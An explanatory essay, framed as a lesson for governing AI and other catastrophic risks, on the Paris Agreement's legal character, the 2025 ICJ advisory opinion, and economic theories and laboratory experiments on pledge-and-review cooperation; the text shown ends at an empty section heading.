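# The Paris Agreement as a model for governing AI and other catastrophic risks: what voluntary pledges can and cannot achieve

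## What does the Paris Agreement require, and what does it leave to each state?

The Paris Agreement is an international treaty on climate change. Governments adopted it on 12 December 2015 at the conference of the parties to the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), and it entered into force on 4 November 2016. It aims to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. Each member state writes its own plan for contributing to that aim, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC) or pledge, and renews it every five years. Experts and other governments then review each state's progress, an arrangement known as pledge and review. This design drew in nearly every state. *Understanding Pledge and Review*, by Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland, counts 193 that ratified the treaty.

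That breadth makes the Paris Agreement an obvious candidate to copy for other global dangers, including advanced AI. Whether to copy it depends first on what obligations its members have to one another, which popular accounts often get wrong.

### Binding, soft and enforceable

The Paris Agreement is a treaty under international law, though many people describe it as "non-binding". The confusion comes partly from the word "treaty", which in American law means an agreement that the President sends to the Senate for its consent. In international law, it means any written agreement between states that international law governs. In November 2015 John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, said the coming deal would "definitely not be a treaty", and François Hollande, the French president, replied that without a legally binding deal there would be no accord at all. *The Legal Character of the Paris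 Agreement* (Bodansky, 2015), a primer for the conference, recounts the exchange.

After the conference, Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, called Paris "essentially a statement of good intentions" because it lacks sanctions, and the international lawyer Richard Falk called it "voluntary". In *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, a longer article with the same title as his primer, Bodansky (2016) replies that both conflated several separate questions.

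A rule is binding if it creates a duty under international law, even if no one can make a state comply. Soft law covers the declarations, codes and targets that states accept without a legal duty to carry them out. Enforcement typically means applying sanctions to induce compliance. Whether a rule is binding doesn't determine whether it is enforced. Many treaties, perhaps most, create binding duties but provide little enforcement. Sanctions can also back a norm that is not law. The Pelly Amendment, an American statute, provides for trade sanctions against states that undermine an international conservation programme, even if they have broken no legal rule.

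The Paris Agreement is a binding treaty that contains soft provisions, a combination that Lawrence and Wong (2017), in *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement*, call "treaty soft law". It broadly requires states to follow set procedures but lets them choose the content of their pledges. This summary has needed more qualification since July 2025, when the International Court of Justice considered how free that choice is.

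### How the treaty got this form

Self-chosen targets came out of the disappointing 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen. Many people expected the conference to produce a new treaty to follow the Kyoto Protocol, which had set binding emission targets for developed countries only. Instead it produced the Copenhagen Accord, a political agreement under which each state chose its own voluntary target and the UNFCCC secretariat compiled the list. Lawrence and Wong point out that the conference only "took note" of the Accord rather than adopting it. A year later, in Cancún, governments brought the scheme formally into the UNFCCC process, still without making it binding.

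Negotiations for a successor opened in Durban in 2011, and governments argued over its legal form until the conference was more than 36 hours over schedule. The European Union, the United States, small island states and others wanted a new legal agreement, while India wanted to keep open the option of only a conference decision. They settled on "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". Bodansky says nobody could state with authority what the last phrase meant, which allowed both sides to keep their positions. At Warsaw in 2013, the two co-chairs of the talks put forward the decision that introduced nationally determined contributions, as one of them recalls in a publication from the research institute IIED (2021). By early 2015, the lawyers had more or less agreed that the result would have to be a treaty.

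Negotiators still had to settle the legal status of the pledges. The European Union had given up on a duty to "achieve" them and now wanted a duty to "implement" them. The United States would accept neither. Republicans controlled the Senate, so American negotiators needed a text that the President could join on his own authority. This ruled out a binding emissions target, because the President alone could accept only duties that were procedural, that the Senate had already approved when it consented to the 1992 Convention, or that matched existing US law.

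The US Senate was one reason for this design, and another was that China and India had also rejected Kyoto-style targets for themselves. But the United States backed the European Union on strict rules for submitting pledges and reporting on them, which is why the treaty's procedural requirements are comparatively strong.

### The text, article by article

In a treaty, the verb usually determines whether a provision is binding. "Shall" normally creates a duty, "should" makes a recommendation, and words such as "will" or "aim" normally express an expectation or a goal. The subject of the sentence also matters, because "Each Party" puts the duty on every state separately, whereas "Parties" may bind them only as a group. Under Article 4.5, support "shall be provided" to developing countries, but the article doesn't specify who must provide it. The wording below comes from the official text, the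 UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*.

**The temperature goal (Article 2).** The treaty "aims to strengthen the global response" to climate change, including by holding warming to the levels given above. The parties share this goal collectively, so no single state has broken Article 2 if the world passes 1.5°C.

Under Article 4.2, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive pledges that it intends to achieve, and under Article 4.9 it "shall communicate" one every five years. Both duties are binding on each state. According to Bodansky, the filing date is also binding, because Article 4.9 gives legal force to the conference's decision that states must submit future pledges nine to twelve months before the relevant climate summit. For the first round, however, the UNFCCC conference only repeated its "invitation" to states that had not yet sent a pledge, in the decision that adopted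 the treaty.

**The duty to act on it (Article 4.2 again).** Under the second sentence, "Parties shall pursue domestic mitigation measures", with the "aim" of meeting the goals in their pledges. Bodansky concluded in 2016 that this creates no individual duty to implement or achieve a pledge, because states need only "pursue" measures, the subject is "Parties" rather than "each Party", and lawyers generally thought that a very similar "aim" in the 1992 Convention created no duty. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, has since read the sentence more strictly in an advisory opinion, a formal answer to a UN body's legal question. According to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), "Parties" here means every party individually, and each must make its best efforts, including taking measures reasonably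 capable of achieving its pledge. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, as opposed to an obligation of result, which a state breaks simply by failing to achieve the result. On either reading, a state that makes a proper effort but misses its target has not violated the treaty.

**The ratchet (Article 4.3).** Each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition", in light of its responsibilities, capabilities and circumstances. This expectation that pledges only get stronger is called the ratchet. Lawrence and Wong read the provision as soft because the drafters chose "will" over "shall", but the ICJ disagrees.

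Under Article 4.4, developed countries "should" take the lead by setting absolute emission targets that cover the whole economy. The final draft used "shall", which would have created a new substantive duty, arguably beyond what the US President could accept alone. Officials treated the word as a mistake and corrected it to "should". This was the last point that negotiators settled in Paris. Developing countries are only "encouraged to move over time" towards such targets.

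Under Article 9.1, developed countries "shall provide financial resources" to developing ones. This duty is binding, but it continues one they already had under the 1992 Convention, and the article doesn't specify an amount.

Under Article 13, each party "shall regularly provide" an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and the information needed to track progress on its pledge. Experts review these reports, and the state then takes part in a discussion with other governments. The review must be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respect sovereignty. Reviewers check whether a state is carrying out its pledge and where its reporting could improve, but, as Raiser and colleagues explain, they do not assess whether the pledge itself is adequate.

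Article 14 requires the parties to assess their collective progress every five years, starting in 2023, in a "global stocktake". The results are supposed to inform their next pledges. Under the rules, they may not judge whether any individual state is doing enough. In the first stocktake, the parties concluded that they were "not yet collectively on track".

Article 15 sets up a compliance committee of twelve experts. They check procedural matters, such as whether a state filed its pledge on time and with the right information, and can make recommendations. The treaty requires them to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". *The Paris Agreement (2016)*, a critical article in an Australian law journal, says this is not a meaningful compliance mechanism. Some states had sought a stronger one.

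Article 27 bars reservations, so a state cannot join the Paris Agreement and opt out of particular articles. Article 28 allows a state to withdraw from the whole agreement, as the United States has done. A state can give notice once three years have passed since the agreement took effect for it, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice.

| Provision | Key wording | What follows if a state ignores it |
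|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Temperature goal | "aims to strengthen the global response" | No individual breach, because the goal is collective |
| 4.2 Having a pledge | "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" | A breach of the treaty; the committee can make recommendations but cannot penalise |
| 4.2 Acting on it | "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures" | Missing the target is no breach; failing to make a serious effort is one, according to the ICJ |
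| 4.3 Ratchet | "will represent a progression" | A breach according to the ICJ, though no treaty body rules on whether a pledge is ambitious enough |
| 4.4 Economy-wide targets | "should continue taking the lead" | No breach of this article; other states can criticise |
| 4.9 Renewal | "shall communicate" every five years | A breach; the committee can take up a late or missing pledge |
| 13.7 Reports | "shall regularly provide" | A breach; reviewers and the committee can point it out |
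| 14 Stocktake | outcome "shall inform Parties" | The stocktake singles out no state, so the omission may pass without remark |
| 15 Committee | "non-adversarial and non-punitive" | A state that disregards a recommendation faces no penalty under the treaty |
| 28 Withdrawal | "at any time after three years" | A state that stops cooperating without giving notice remains bound |

### What one pledge commits a state to

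China's first pledge, made in June 2015 and since renewed, is a carefully worded example. Lawrence and Wong report two main elements: carbon dioxide emissions would peak "around" 2030, and emissions per unit of gross domestic product would fall by 60 to 65 per cent from their 2005 level.

The second figure limits emissions per unit of output, so total emissions can still rise. If an economy grows to four times its 2005 size while emissions per unit of output fall by 60 per cent, total emissions reach 1.6 times their 2005 level (4 × 0.4), and the state has kept its promise in full. A developed country that made this kind of pledge would go against the recommendation in Article 4.4, but it would not breach a duty under that article. China did not go against the recommendation because it is a developing country.

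By joining the treaty, China took on a duty to maintain a pledge, account for it, report its emissions, submit to expert review and make a new pledge every five years. It must also adopt domestic measures aimed at meeting its pledge, but it is not obliged to achieve the 60 per cent. If the real figure turned out to be 50, the miss alone would not put China in breach. Another government would have to show that China had not seriously tried, which is much harder than showing that it missed a number. "Around 2030" makes this harder still, since a peak in 2032 might or might not count as a miss. Such vague wording is a separate weakness from the lack of a duty to achieve the pledge. Even a binding promise to peak "around" some year would constrain a government very little. If a pledge is precise, everybody can at least see whether the government kept it, even when it isn't binding.

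### How free are states to choose? The 2025 advisory opinion

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) what international law requires of states on climate change. The Court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), this was only the fifth time it had issued a unanimous advisory opinion.

The Court rejected several governments' argument that the content of a pledge is "self-defined". According to the United Nations text of the opinion, Article 4.2 sets no requirements for content but doesn't grant unlimited discretion either. The Court read the "will" of Article 4.3 as prescriptive, so pledges must become more demanding over time, and it held that "highest possible ambition" is a standard that a state can fail to meet. It added that the duties to explain and account for pledges would be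 "meaningless" if states could put whatever they liked in them. States therefore have only "limited" discretion. Each must do its utmost, and the pledges taken together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The Court treats this limit as the treaty's primary goal because later conference decisions had settled on it.

The Court's reading goes beyond what the negotiators seem to have thought they were agreeing to. They had spent years choosing verbs that would keep the content of pledges out of the binding part, and the verbs alone would support Lawrence and Wong. The Court reached its reading by interpreting the treaty together with the rest of international law, above all the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. (Customary law binds states without a treaty because they generally follow it as law.) Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice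 Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, approves of this reading and calls it harmonious.

The phrase "taken together" makes the standard hard to apply to any one state. No state controls the sum of all pledges, and the Court offers no formula for dividing it up. It does list factors that should raise or lower the standard for a given state, such as its historical emissions and level of development. But a government accused of pledging too little can accept all of this and still argue that other states are responsible for the shortfall. The treaty gives no one the power to settle that argument, since its review bodies may not judge whether an individual pledge is adequate. Another state could try to sue. Article 24 carries over the dispute settlement rules of the 1992 Convention, but the Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the ICJ's jurisdiction is not compulsory, so the Court can rule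 against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction.

The opinion is not binding. A judgment between two states binds both of them, while an advisory opinion gives the body that requested it the Court's view of the law. But Brown (2025), a judge who lectured on the subject at Lincoln's Inn in London, holds that the legal pronouncements in advisory opinions carry no less weight and authority than those in judgments, and that they leave states less room to judge for themselves whether their conduct is legal. A government can no longer claim with much credibility that its pledge is purely its own business, though the treaty provides no penalty for claiming it.

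The opinion may matter most for the duties it recognizes outside the treaty. Some high-emitting countries had argued that states' climate obligations come only or mainly from the climate treaties. The court rejected that argument, and IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) calls the rejection crucial. The customary duties to prevent harm and to cooperate apply to every state, whether or not it belongs to the Paris Agreement. Complying with the climate treaties suggests that a state is substantially meeting those duties, while a state outside the treaties must show in other ways that its policies meet them.

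## How are pledges that nobody enforces supposed to work?

A government that misses its Paris target faces no penalty, and some of the treaty's supporters think this is good. Anne-Marie Slaughter meant her remark about "good intentions" as a defence of the treaty. In a December 2015 essay for Project Syndicate, she argued that the agreement's failings as a traditional treaty are its greatest strengths as a model for governing global problems.

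She argued that the climate problem and the technologies for tackling it change faster than governments can negotiate, so fixed commitments would be out of date by the time states agreed on them, while renewable pledges could keep up. She also thought that no uniform set of obligations could suit 195 countries, some desperately poor and others rich, and that a country's own government and citizens are better placed to work out what it can achieve.

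Her boldest claim is that countries would "try to outdo one another" instead of suing one another, while journalists, activists, scientists and businesses publicized their successes and failures. She also welcomed private money. During the conference Bill Gates announced a $2 billion clean energy fund, and its investors planned to work with some 20 governments that had promised to double their own spending.

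Slaughter doesn't explain why a country would want to win this contest when it could leave the emissions cuts to others and still benefit from a safer climate. Economists call this free riding. Supporters of the Paris design have several answers.

One argument for voluntary pledges is that more countries are willing to make them. Only 37 countries had emissions targets in the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, while every major emitter made a pledge for Paris. And because no pledge depends on another country's, one country's failure gives the others no new reason to abandon their own.

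Another answer is conditional cooperation, the willingness to do one's share as long as others do theirs. Governments can start with modest pledges, watch whether others keep theirs, and then promise more. The political scientist David Victor made this argument before Paris, though he expected that major cuts would eventually need "a much more integrated global treaty". *Why Pledge-and-Review Doesn't Work*, a campaign page for carbon pricing, objects that the system provides very little reciprocity. This seems right about the treaty text, which doesn't make one country's pledge rise or fall with another's, so governments would have to supply the reciprocity themselves.

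A pledge may also change politics at home. Campaigners can hold a government to a target it chose itself, which is harder to dismiss than a demand from abroad. Investors financing a power station that will run for forty years have to guess what governments will allow in 2050, and a long-term goal that nearly every state has accepted makes a coal plant look riskier. But this only works if investors believe governments will pursue the goal, and a government that keeps missing its targets will struggle to convince them.

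### Catalytic cooperation

Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, combines many of these ideas into a theory in *Catalytic cooperation* (2018). He argues that the main obstacle to climate action is often weak motivation rather than free riding. In his view, many governments have too little reason to act in the first place, and early action by others can give them one.

He starts from the standard model of collective action, in which a country's payoff from acting is

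*v*[*P*(*A*)] − *c*(*a*)

Here *A* is the total action by all countries, *P*(*A*) is the public good it produces, *v* is the value this country places on that good, and *c*(*a*) is the cost of its own contribution. If the cost exceeds the value for a typical country, no country acts without a guarantee that others will too. Hale changes the model in three ways.

He adds a private benefit, *b*(*a*), which goes only to the country that acts. Closing coal plants cleans the local air, for example, and building wind farms reduces dependence on imported fuel. He also lets countries differ. A small island state may value a stable climate enough to act alone, and a country with plenty of rivers can generate clean electricity cheaply. Finally, he lets costs fall and benefits rise as total action grows, which economists call increasing returns.

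Wind power is his best example. In the 1980s California led the world in installing turbines, many of them from Danish manufacturers. Those manufacturers then interested their own government in wind power, and it introduced generous incentives. Germany passed California in 1996, and its large market cut costs further and drew in Chinese producers. Soon China and Texas, neither known for green politics, were installing more wind power than Europe or California. Between 1970 and 2000 California spent $986 million on research and subsidies for wind, Denmark $709 million and Germany $1.9 billion, and the cost of wind power fell by 85 per cent.

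Turbine makers and their employees also become a lobby for continuing the policy, and as their industry grows, they can stand up to coal and oil companies. If costs fall far enough, the process reaches a tipping point after which even reluctant countries prefer to act, whatever others do. Flexible pledges are meant to help by letting keen countries go first and reluctant ones start with a small step, while the five-year cycle gives every country a chance to promise more once acting has become cheaper.

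The wind story is good evidence for increasing returns but much weaker evidence for pledges, because most of it happened before 2000, without any system of pledge and review. Hale acknowledges that cheaper technology spreads through markets and that international institutions play only a complementary role. *Why Pledge-and-Review Doesn't Work* makes the same point about China. It claims that smog had virtually stopped the growth of Chinese coal use by 2014, and that China then wrote this change into its pledge. An advocacy page is a weak source for the history, but if it is right, the pledge did not cause the change, even though clean air is just the kind of private benefit Hale has in mind.

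Hale accepts that free riding can matter. He thinks sanctions and binding agreements will still be necessary if too few countries are willing to go first, if costs fall too slowly, or if there is a large gap between the keen countries and the next most willing. His theory also works badly where contributions achieve nothing until they reach some threshold, because a small country acting alone then gets no public benefit. The published version, *Catalytic Cooperation* (Hale 2020), attributes the three features only to "important elements" of climate mitigation.

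### Why large agreements unravel

The economist Scott Barrett developed the best-known objection to relying on voluntary cooperation. No world government can make a state join a treaty or stay in one, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it, given what the others would do if that member left. Barrett set out an early version of the theory in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and a simpler one that needs only arithmetic in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998).

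In a simple model, ten identical countries can each cut their emissions or carry on as before. A country that cuts loses 1, but its cut gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. A country that cuts alone therefore has a net loss of 0.7, so none will. But if all ten cut, each receives 3 in benefits and loses 1, for a net gain of 2 each and 20 in total.

In Barrett's model, countries first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then decide together whether to cut emissions, based on what is best for the group, while each outsider decides for itself. Barrett generously assumes that members always keep their word, to show that the problem remains even when nobody cheats.

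| Countries that cut | Gain to each of them | Gain to each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 18 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – | 20 |

Suppose all ten countries have joined and one considers leaving. The other nine would keep cutting, because each would still gain 1.7, compared with nothing if they all stopped. The country gets 2.7 by leaving and 2 by staying, so it leaves. The same reasoning applies with nine members, eight, and so on down to five, when a member gets 0.5 by staying and 1.2 by leaving.

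With four members, no member gains by leaving, which economists call internal stability. If one left, the remaining three would each lose 0.1 by cutting, so they would stop, and the country that left would get nothing instead of the 0.2 it gets as a member. No fifth country wants to join either, because its gain would drop from 1.2 to 0.5. This is called external stability. The four members together gain 0.8 and the six free riders together gain 7.2, which makes 8 in total, or 40 per cent of what full cooperation would achieve.

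In general, if a cut costs *c* and gives every country a benefit of *d*, each of *k* members gains *dk* − *c* when they all cut. This gain is positive only if *k* is greater than *c*/*d*, and the stable membership is the smallest whole number above that ratio. Here *c*/*d* is 1/0.3, or about 3.33, so the stable membership is four.

Under this rule, large agreements are stable when they achieve little, because the other members would stop cutting if one left. If each cut gave every country only 0.11, all ten would stay in the agreement, but the total gain from full cooperation would be 1. When cooperation is very valuable, the others would keep cutting after a country left, and every country knows this. If each cut gave every country 0.6, full cooperation would be worth 50, but only two countries would stay, for a total gain of 10.

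Governments meet every year and could punish a free rider later, but Barrett argues that they wouldn't carry out the threat. In theory, patient countries can sustain full cooperation by threatening to stop cutting emissions forever if anyone defects. But after one of the ten left, the other nine would each have to give up 1.7 every year to punish it. They would do better to meet again and agree to forget the matter.

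Real countries are not identical, and the number four depends on the figures in the example, but small numbers recur in this literature. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) cites a proof that at most four countries will stay in an agreement, however many exist, if costs and benefits follow quadratic curves, which is a common assumption. It also cites a model with unequal countries, in which large agreements form only if they include members that contribute little to the common good.

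### More members or more effort

If an ambitious agreement loses most of its members, negotiators can ask for less. To see how much less, suppose ten countries each choose how far to cut their emissions. Each unit of cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs the country that makes the cuts *q*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country that considers only its own interests cuts 1 unit. If all ten did what was best for the group, each would cut 10.

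Now suppose an agreement requires each member to cut 1 unit for itself plus *w* units for every other member. If *w* is 1, the members do what is best for them as a group. A smaller *w* makes the agreement less demanding.

Consider a country that would bring the membership to *k*. If it joins, it has to cut an extra *w*(*k* − 1) units on behalf of the others. Call this amount *s*. Each of the others also cuts *w* more on its behalf, which adds up to another *s*. Joining therefore raises total cuts by 2*s*, and that is what it is worth to the new member. The extra cost is *s* + *s*²/2. Joining pays as long as

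2*s* ≥ *s* + *s*²/2, which means *s* ≤ 2.

So the number of other members, multiplied by what each country does for each of them (*w*), cannot exceed 2. A demanding agreement with *w* = 1 can have two other members, so it keeps three countries, and the total gain over having no agreement is 48. An undemanding agreement with *w* = 2/9 keeps all ten countries, and the total gain is 160. Full cooperation would bring a gain of 405.

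In this example the shallow agreement is clearly better than the deep one, though it still misses most of the possible gain. Barrett, the scholar whose work critics of Paris most often use, reaches a similar conclusion in a paper on what he calls consensus treaties. He finds that countries will often do better with a treaty that is "broad but shallow" than with one that is "narrow but deep", which is a respectable argument for an agreement like Paris.

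Near-universal membership is very weak evidence that Paris has overcome free riding. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that free riding takes a different form in a consensus treaty, where everybody joins but does too little. Good compliance is similarly weak evidence, since countries may have promised only what they would have been happy to do anyway.

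The political scientist Michael Gilligan (2004) disputes that broad agreements have to be shallow. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* shows that for many problems the trade-off comes from assuming that all members must adopt identical policies. If each can set its own level, as under Paris, a reluctant state can join without lowering what the others commit to. This is a good answer to one worry about large agreements, but it doesn't seem to answer Barrett's, because the countries in the examples above are identical, so none is holding the others back, and they still leave.

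In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty must change states' incentives by enforcing both participation and compliance. He doubts that states would carry out strong trade restrictions or regard them as legitimate, and recommends addressing the problem through separate but linked agreements, including some on individual gases.

### Where Hale and Barrett agree

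The two theories conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the original ten-country example, free riding disappears once the cost of a cut falls below 0.3, because each country then gains from cutting alone. Barrett accepts this, and says that for industrial countries the benefit of banning chemicals that destroy the ozone layer was so large relative to the cost that each would have wanted to do it unilaterally. Hale claims that early action can make other problems ones where each country gains from acting alone.

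Suppose the cost of a cut starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 each time a country makes one. The first country will cut only if its private benefits, such as cleaner air, are above 0.7. The second needs more than 0.6, the third more than 0.5, and so on. Once eight have cut, the cost is down to 0.2 and the last two will cut even without private benefits. But if only two countries have cut and none of the other eight would gain more than 0.4 privately, the cuts stop and those eight face Barrett's problem again.

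So the disagreement is largely about facts: how quickly costs fall, how many countries will go first, and how evenly the rest vary in their readiness to follow. These facts can differ between parts of the same problem. Solar panels became 75 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2015, according to Hale's figures, and in many places governments now have reason to choose them without a treaty. Hale also describes governments and firms, such as corrupt regimes with large oil reserves, that would lose more than they gained by acting, even if everyone else cooperated.

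### Harstad's bargaining model

Neither theory covers in detail how countries decide what to pledge. The economist Bård Harstad studies this step in *A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining* (2022). In most models of bargaining, one party proposes a complete deal for everybody. In his model, each country proposes only its own contribution, and all of them do so at the same time. Each country then accepts or rejects the whole list of pledges. If all accept, the deal is done; otherwise, they start again after a delay.

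A country accepts a list of pledges if the list is at least as good for it as waiting for the next one. Suppose a country expects the next list to be worth 100 to it, and waiting would reduce that value by 2 per cent. It will accept anything worth 98 or more. The others know this, so each can trim its pledge slightly and still get approval. But they could do the same in the next round, and in the one after that, so the country has no good reason to expect 100 next time. If there is no uncertainty, the expectation keeps falling until each country pledges only what it would have done on its own.

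Now suppose that nobody knows how patient the others will be when they decide. A government facing an election may want a deal quickly, while one busy with other matters may be willing to wait. If waiting could reduce the deal's value by anything from zero to 4 per cent, with every figure equally likely, then trimming the list so that it is worth 99 carries a one in four chance of rejection. A country will hesitate to risk the whole deal for such a small gain. In this model, only the fear of rejection keeps countries from pledging less.

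How much the risk of rejection raises pledges depends on the circumstances. In Harstad's simplest example, two countries each make a contribution that costs them more as it grows and benefits only the other. Suppose each country's impatience is equally likely to take any value from zero to twice its average, independently of the other's. Under his formula, each country then pledges half of what would be best for the two together, which gives them three quarters of the possible gain. Pledges are lower if the same events make all countries patient at once, because a patient country has less to fear from a rejection. They are higher when more countries benefit from the contributions, since more governments might say no.

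These results depend on Harstad's simplifying assumption that countries do not react to who trimmed a pledge in earlier rounds. If they did, and if rounds followed each other quickly, they could sustain almost any deal by threatening to switch to one that was worse for whoever trimmed a pledge. Harstad sets this possibility aside partly because governments replace their negotiators so often that the new ones may not remember who did.

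A bigger difficulty is that the model fits Paris reasonably well only for the run-up to 2015. States had to adopt the treaty by consensus, and six years earlier a small group led by Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela had stopped the Copenhagen conference from adopting its Accord. But the treaty gives states no vote on one another's later pledges. A government that submits a weak pledge today risks criticism, but it no longer risks losing the whole deal. If Harstad is right about why countries pledge more than they have to, they have had less reason to do so since the treaty took effect.

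Harstad (2018), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, also finds that pledge-and-review leads to smaller cuts, which makes joining cheaper and the agreement larger. He thinks this explains why governments preferred a Kyoto-style treaty in the 1990s, when fewer countries mattered to the outcome, and a Paris-style one after several developing economies had grown. From the same finding, he argues that the main benefit of linking climate policy to trade is that countries could bargain for deeper cuts without losing too many members.

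### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Slaughter: open competition | Governments raise weak pledges after public comparison with others | Reviews expose weak pledges and governments leave them unchanged |
| Hale: catalytic cooperation | Early action makes later action cheaper, and reluctant countries follow without penalties | Costs fall but reluctant countries still don't act, or too few countries go first |
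| Barrett: self-enforcing agreements | Nearly all countries join a shallow agreement and do little more than they would have done alone | Many countries make large, costly cuts because of the agreement, with no penalty for staying out |
| Harstad: pledge-and-review bargaining | Countries pledge more than they would do alone only when they are unsure what others will accept | Pledges rise just as much when there is no such uncertainty |

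Falling emissions alone would not show which theory is right. If solar power becomes cheaper than coal, Hale and Barrett both expect countries to build it, and Barrett would add that they needed no treaty to do so. To credit the pledges, one has to compare what countries did with what they would have done without pledges, which no one can observe. The timing of policy changes can help. If a government tightened its policies soon after a review and before the technology became cheaper, that would support Slaughter's theory.

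Harstad's prediction is the easiest to test directly, because an experimenter can add or remove the uncertainty while keeping everything else the same. Lippert and Tremewan (2021) did this in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*.

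## Does public review of pledges change behaviour?

Lippert and Tremewan found close to the opposite of what Harstad's model predicts. Their 310 participants in Auckland played in pairs. Each player had 12 units of money and could put some of them into a common pot, and every unit in the pot paid each player 0.75. Giving a unit therefore left the giver 0.25 worse off and the partner 0.75 better off. In one version, the players chose how much to give. In the other three, they made pledges and then voted on them. The pledges took effect automatically if both players approved; otherwise, nobody gave anything and each player received a fallback payment.

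The experimenters varied the fallback to test the role of uncertainty. In one version it was always 12. In another it was either 6 or 18, and players learned which only after they had pledged. Players pledged 7.6 on average with the fixed fallback and 6.2 with the uncertain one. In theory, they should pledge at most 2 in the first case and all 12 in the second, because a partner with a good fallback will refuse a poor offer. After the votes, contributions averaged 5.5 with the fixed fallback and 3.3 with the uncertain one, compared with 2.6 when there was no vote. Earnings were about 10 per cent higher with a vote than without one, whether or not the fallback was uncertain. With the fixed fallback, the improvement lasted for all twenty rounds, although contributions in such games normally decline.

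The vote seems to help because it lets a generous player make a high pledge without risk. Suppose one player pledges 12 and the other 6. If both approve, the first gets 13.5 and the second 19.5. If the first refuses, both get 12, so the generous player loses 1.5 and the stingy one 7.5. Uncertainty may have weakened the threat of refusal by making people more forgiving. Players in the version with uncertainty voted more often for deals that lost them money and helped their partner.

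This is encouraging for pledge and review, but "review" here means that either player can veto the pledges, which take effect automatically once both approve. Under the Paris Agreement, governments can only comment on each other's pledges, so a closer test would have to limit reviewers to commenting.

### Grades without consequences

In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether reviewing pledges changes behaviour, using 195 students in Magdeburg who played in groups of five. Each player had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or give them to the group. The black chips represented cheap ways of cutting emissions and the red chips expensive ones, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air, although the instructions never mentioned the climate.

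Every chip a player gave, of either colour, paid €0.05 to each of the five players. If the group gave 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this catastrophe fell linearly, reaching zero if the group gave all 100. The group had only 25 cheap chips, so it had to give some expensive ones to get past 50.

Suppose the group has already given 50 chips and a player is thinking about adding a red one. The next 50 chips reduce the chance of catastrophe from 100 per cent to zero, so each chip lowers it by 2 percentage points and saves each player an expected €0.40 of the €20 loss. With the €0.05 that every chip pays, the extra chip is worth an expected €0.45 to each player, or €2.25 to all five. But it costs the giver €1, so the group gains €1.25 overall while the giver loses €0.55.

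Below the threshold, a red chip loses money even for the group, because it costs €1 and returns €0.25 in total. Giving red chips therefore made sense only for players who expected others to give a lot. If everybody gave everything, each player would end up with €24, including €19 that each received at the start and could not spend on chips. If nobody gave anything, each would end up with €14.50. Players still had an incentive to hold back, because one who kept every chip while the other four gave all of theirs could expect €30.50.

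Players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged a number of chips. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Players then contributed chips in two stages, and after the first they saw what everyone had given. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw each player's average grade. The grades did not affect earnings. Depending on the version, players gave the grades after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end.

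Review raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. Players proposed targets about 13 chips higher when they expected grades after the pledges or at the end, and pledges rose somewhat in all three versions with review. Contributions barely changed when the grades came after the pledges or halfway through. When the grades came at the end, contributions were 19 per cent higher than without review, at roughly 69 chips instead of 58, which lowered the chance of catastrophe from 84 per cent to 62 per cent.

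Even this result is uncertain. If review made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine, and researchers usually look for one in twenty or less. But each version had only nine or ten groups, and the groups with late grades gave anything from 25 to 95 chips. An experiment this small could easily miss a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that review is useless. Even if the 19 per cent is real, the typical group would still be more likely than not to suffer the catastrophe.

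When grades came last, players could not respond to them, so any effect must have come from knowing they would be graded. Barrett and Dannenberg's analysis suggests that the review affected contributions indirectly. Players who expected a review proposed higher targets, higher targets went with higher pledges, and higher pledges led players to expect more of one another. Players who pledged more and expected more also contributed more. The review had no detectable effect on contributions beyond this indirect one.

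The timing also changed what earned a good grade. Right after the pledges, players had only the pledges to judge, and bigger ones got better grades. Halfway through, grades depended on the first contributions and no longer on the pledges. At the end, among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades, because many people who had pledged a lot gave little. Praise for a government's new target may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same audience will judge it ten years later.

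Free riders were a major reason some groups gave little. Eleven of the 39 groups gave at least 75 chips, and only one of those contained a player who gave five or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that gave 50 or fewer averaged 1.66 such players. Other players saw how little the free riders gave and cut their own contributions in the second stage. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm, and they recommend keeping it while adding other kinds of agreement.

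### Keeping a promise that changes nothing

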